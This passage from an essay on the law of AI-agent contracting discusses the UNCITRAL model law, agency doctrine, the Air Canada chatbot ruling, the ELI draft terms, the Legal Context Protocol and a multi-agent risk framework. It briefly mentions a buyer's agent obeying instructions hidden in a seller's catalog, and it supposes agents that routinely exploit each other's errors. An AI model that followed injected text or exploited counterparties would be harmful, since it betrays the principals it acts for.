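The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law, known as UNCITRAL, took a similar approach in its Model Law on Automated Contracting, a template for national legislation that it adopted in July 2024. UNCITRAL (2025) published the text with a guide for lawmakers. It covers both deterministic and non-deterministic systems, and its main rules are short:

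- A contract isn't invalid merely because no person reviewed it or because its terms are in computer code.
- If the parties haven't agreed on another procedure, the law attributes a system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose.
- That person can't avoid attribution merely because the outcome was unexpected.

An optional article softens the last rule. The other side can't rely on a system's action if the user couldn't reasonably have expected it and the other side knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it. This would probably release the buyer from the $10,000 offer. It would do little about a mistaken offer of $1,150, because the seller would have no reason to suspect an error. The model law binds nobody until a country enacts it, and the parties can agree to exclude the optional article.

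### Who answers for an agent's promise?

Under agency law, a human agent's deal binds the principal if the principal gave the agent authority, led the other side to believe it had authority, or approved the deal afterwards. Otherwise, the other side can usually sue the agent personally. That remedy is useless against an AI agent, which has no legal personality and no money of its own. In October 2025, the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine observed that courts had yet to apply these principles to autonomous AI systems.

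A simpler approach treats the agent as a tool, like a vending machine, whose owner has to honor its sales. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every American state has adopted, accepts contracts between "electronic agents" even if no person reviewed them. This makes the seller's position clear, but it can be hard on a buyer whose agent followed instructions hidden in a catalog. It also leaves open what the buyer agreed to. Mondaq's *Contracting by Agent* notes that existing doctrine developed around acts such as browsing and clicking, while a purchase through an agent may depend largely on discretion the buyer delegated earlier.

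Lawmakers and tribunals have been reluctant to let principals blame their AI systems. Air Canada's chatbot misinformed a passenger about a bereavement discount, and the airline suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. In 2024, a British Columbia tribunal rejected this argument and awarded the passenger about 812 Canadian dollars. A California law in force since January 2026 bars defendants that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously.

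Neither of these settles when an agent's acceptance forms a contract. Fenwick's *Is 2026 the Year of Agentic Payments?* notes that existing US state laws and the main federal proposals aren't aimed specifically at AI agents, and that it is unclear how courts will apply more general rules.

Businesses can settle some of this by contract without waiting for legislators. *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions* (Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner, 2026) offers terms for this purpose. It is a working draft for the European Law Institute, in collaboration with UNCITRAL, and the institute has not yet approved it. The parties can choose from three definitions of an "unexpected outcome".

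Suppose a contract allows orders of up to $5,000, but the buyer has limited its own agent to $1,000, and the agent orders a $4,000 job. Under the first definition, the order is not unexpected, because the contract allows it. Under the second, the answer depends on what the parties could reasonably expect of such a system. Under the third, the order is unexpected because it exceeds the buyer's limit. The third definition protects the buyer best, but it exposes the seller to a limit it can't see.

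The draft also lets the parties list the systems each may use. In one version, a party that uses an unlisted system must compensate the other for any resulting loss and can't plead that the outcome was unexpected. A seller that secretly switched to a cheaper, unlisted model would therefore bear the risk, provided the audit trail revealed the switch.

### A shared record of the terms

On June 24, 2026, the American Arbitration Association and the technology company Integra Ledger launched the Legal Context Protocol, an open standard for recording the terms of agents' deals. Google, IBM and the payment company Circle were among the founding contributors. According to the American Arbitration Association's *Introducing the Legal Context Protocol*, an agent retrieves the terms and checks them against a published hash before committing. The hash goes into the payment record, and each side keeps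 a copy of the terms. If they later disagree, either side can recompute the hash to show which terms applied. The protocol operates outside the payment path, so it doesn't delay or block deals.

A Legal Context Protocol draft from before the launch divides the protections into four levels, and the Legal Context Protocol's *Appendix E* explains their legal significance:

| Level | What happens | What the record can show |
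|---|---|---|
| Informational | The seller posts its terms at a standard web address | Where the terms are, but not whether they have changed |
| Provable | The transaction includes a hash of the terms | Exactly which terms were on offer |
| Signed | The buyer's key signs the hash | Explicit acceptance of those terms |
| Integrated | The published record names a forum, a jurisdiction and legal contacts | Where and how to bring a dispute |

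At the first level, whoever kept better records has the advantage, and that is usually the larger company. The second level removes this advantage.

The association acknowledges that the protocol "does not make an agreement enforceable". According to the appendix, no binding authority has settled whether an agent that goes ahead after finding the posted terms commits its principal to them. Consumer protection law can also override terms that both sides accepted. In the duplicates job, the protocol would prove that the contract contained the words "remove duplicates" but not what the parties meant by them. The association has a financial interest in the protocol, because it earns fees from arbitration and the protocol makes it easy to name an arbitration service.

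### Controls across company boundaries

Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, ask who is in a position to act when something goes wrong between agents. They wrote the framework at Australia's Gradient Institute for the country's industry department, which published it in August. It distinguishes three settings by how much common governance the agents share:

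- **Singular governance.** One organization controls every agent. A buyer that cleans its data with its own agents can read all their logs and stop any of them.
- **Federated governance.** Several organizations follow agreed rules, as on a marketplace. The rules could require every seller to keep logs and accept arbitration, but no member can impose them alone.
- **Open environments.** Agents meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A buyer controls only its own agent.

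A firm should first identify the setting its agent will work in, then decide whether to deploy the agent at all. If it does, it should choose controls that suit the setting and keep supervising the agent. It can require human approval for some actions and, in an open environment, narrow what the agent may do. Other controls, such as shared standards for agents' identities, require organizations to act together.

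The framework assumes that the people behind the agents follow the rules they agreed to. It therefore helps with accidents and badly matched incentives, but it doesn't address a seller who signs the marketplace's rules and then tells their agent to break them.

### How far the law reaches

Unlike escrow and code, a court can judge conduct that nobody thought to mention in the contract, and it can take money that the principal never put into escrow. The law often works without a trial, too. The businessmen Macaulay studied hardly ever sued, but either side could have done so in a serious dispute.

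That threat is weak when the sums are small. If a buyer loses $1,200, three hours with a lawyer who charges $400 an hour would cost as much as the loss. The Legal Context Protocol documentation leaves the choice between arbitration, escrow and other remedies to the parties, because it depends partly on the value of the deal and the cost of recourse. Arbitration may become cheaper. Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution* (2026) reports that the American Arbitration Association is promoting AI tools that analyze evidence and draft settlements while human arbitrators make the final decisions. It is unclear how much further automation can go under federal arbitration law.

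Agents' speed makes late remedies less useful. A seller's agent that completes one careless job a minute will complete about 260,000 more during a six-month court case. A marketplace that can suspend the agent within minutes may therefore prevent more harm than a court, even if the court can bankrupt the agent's owner.

The buyer also has to find that owner. Fisher and McCormack note that a payment through a bank or card network usually leads back to someone whose identity a financial institution has checked, while a payment from a bare cryptocurrency wallet may not lead to anyone. If the owner is abroad, arbitration has an advantage over a lawsuit because more than 170 countries have joined a convention that requires their courts to enforce most foreign arbitration awards. To collect, the buyer still has to find assets there worth seizing.

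The last difficulty is that judges draw on human ideas of fair dealing when they fill a gap in a contract, and they would do so even if justice were instant and free. American sales law defines good faith partly by "reasonable commercial standards", and courts look to the customs of a trade to interpret vague terms. Mance thought the principles of mistake reflected what "honourable and reasonable traders" would consider self-evident. These standards are clearest where many traders already follow them.

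If agents do most of the trading and routinely exploit each other's errors, a seller could argue that everyone in the market expects it. Judges could reject that argument and hold agents to the older standard, but they would then be enforcing a norm they could no longer observe in the market. A court deciding whether the seller should have spent $100 tracing the duplicates would want to know what data cleaners normally do. If most of them are agents instructed to maximize profit, they may normally guess rather than trace the duplicates.
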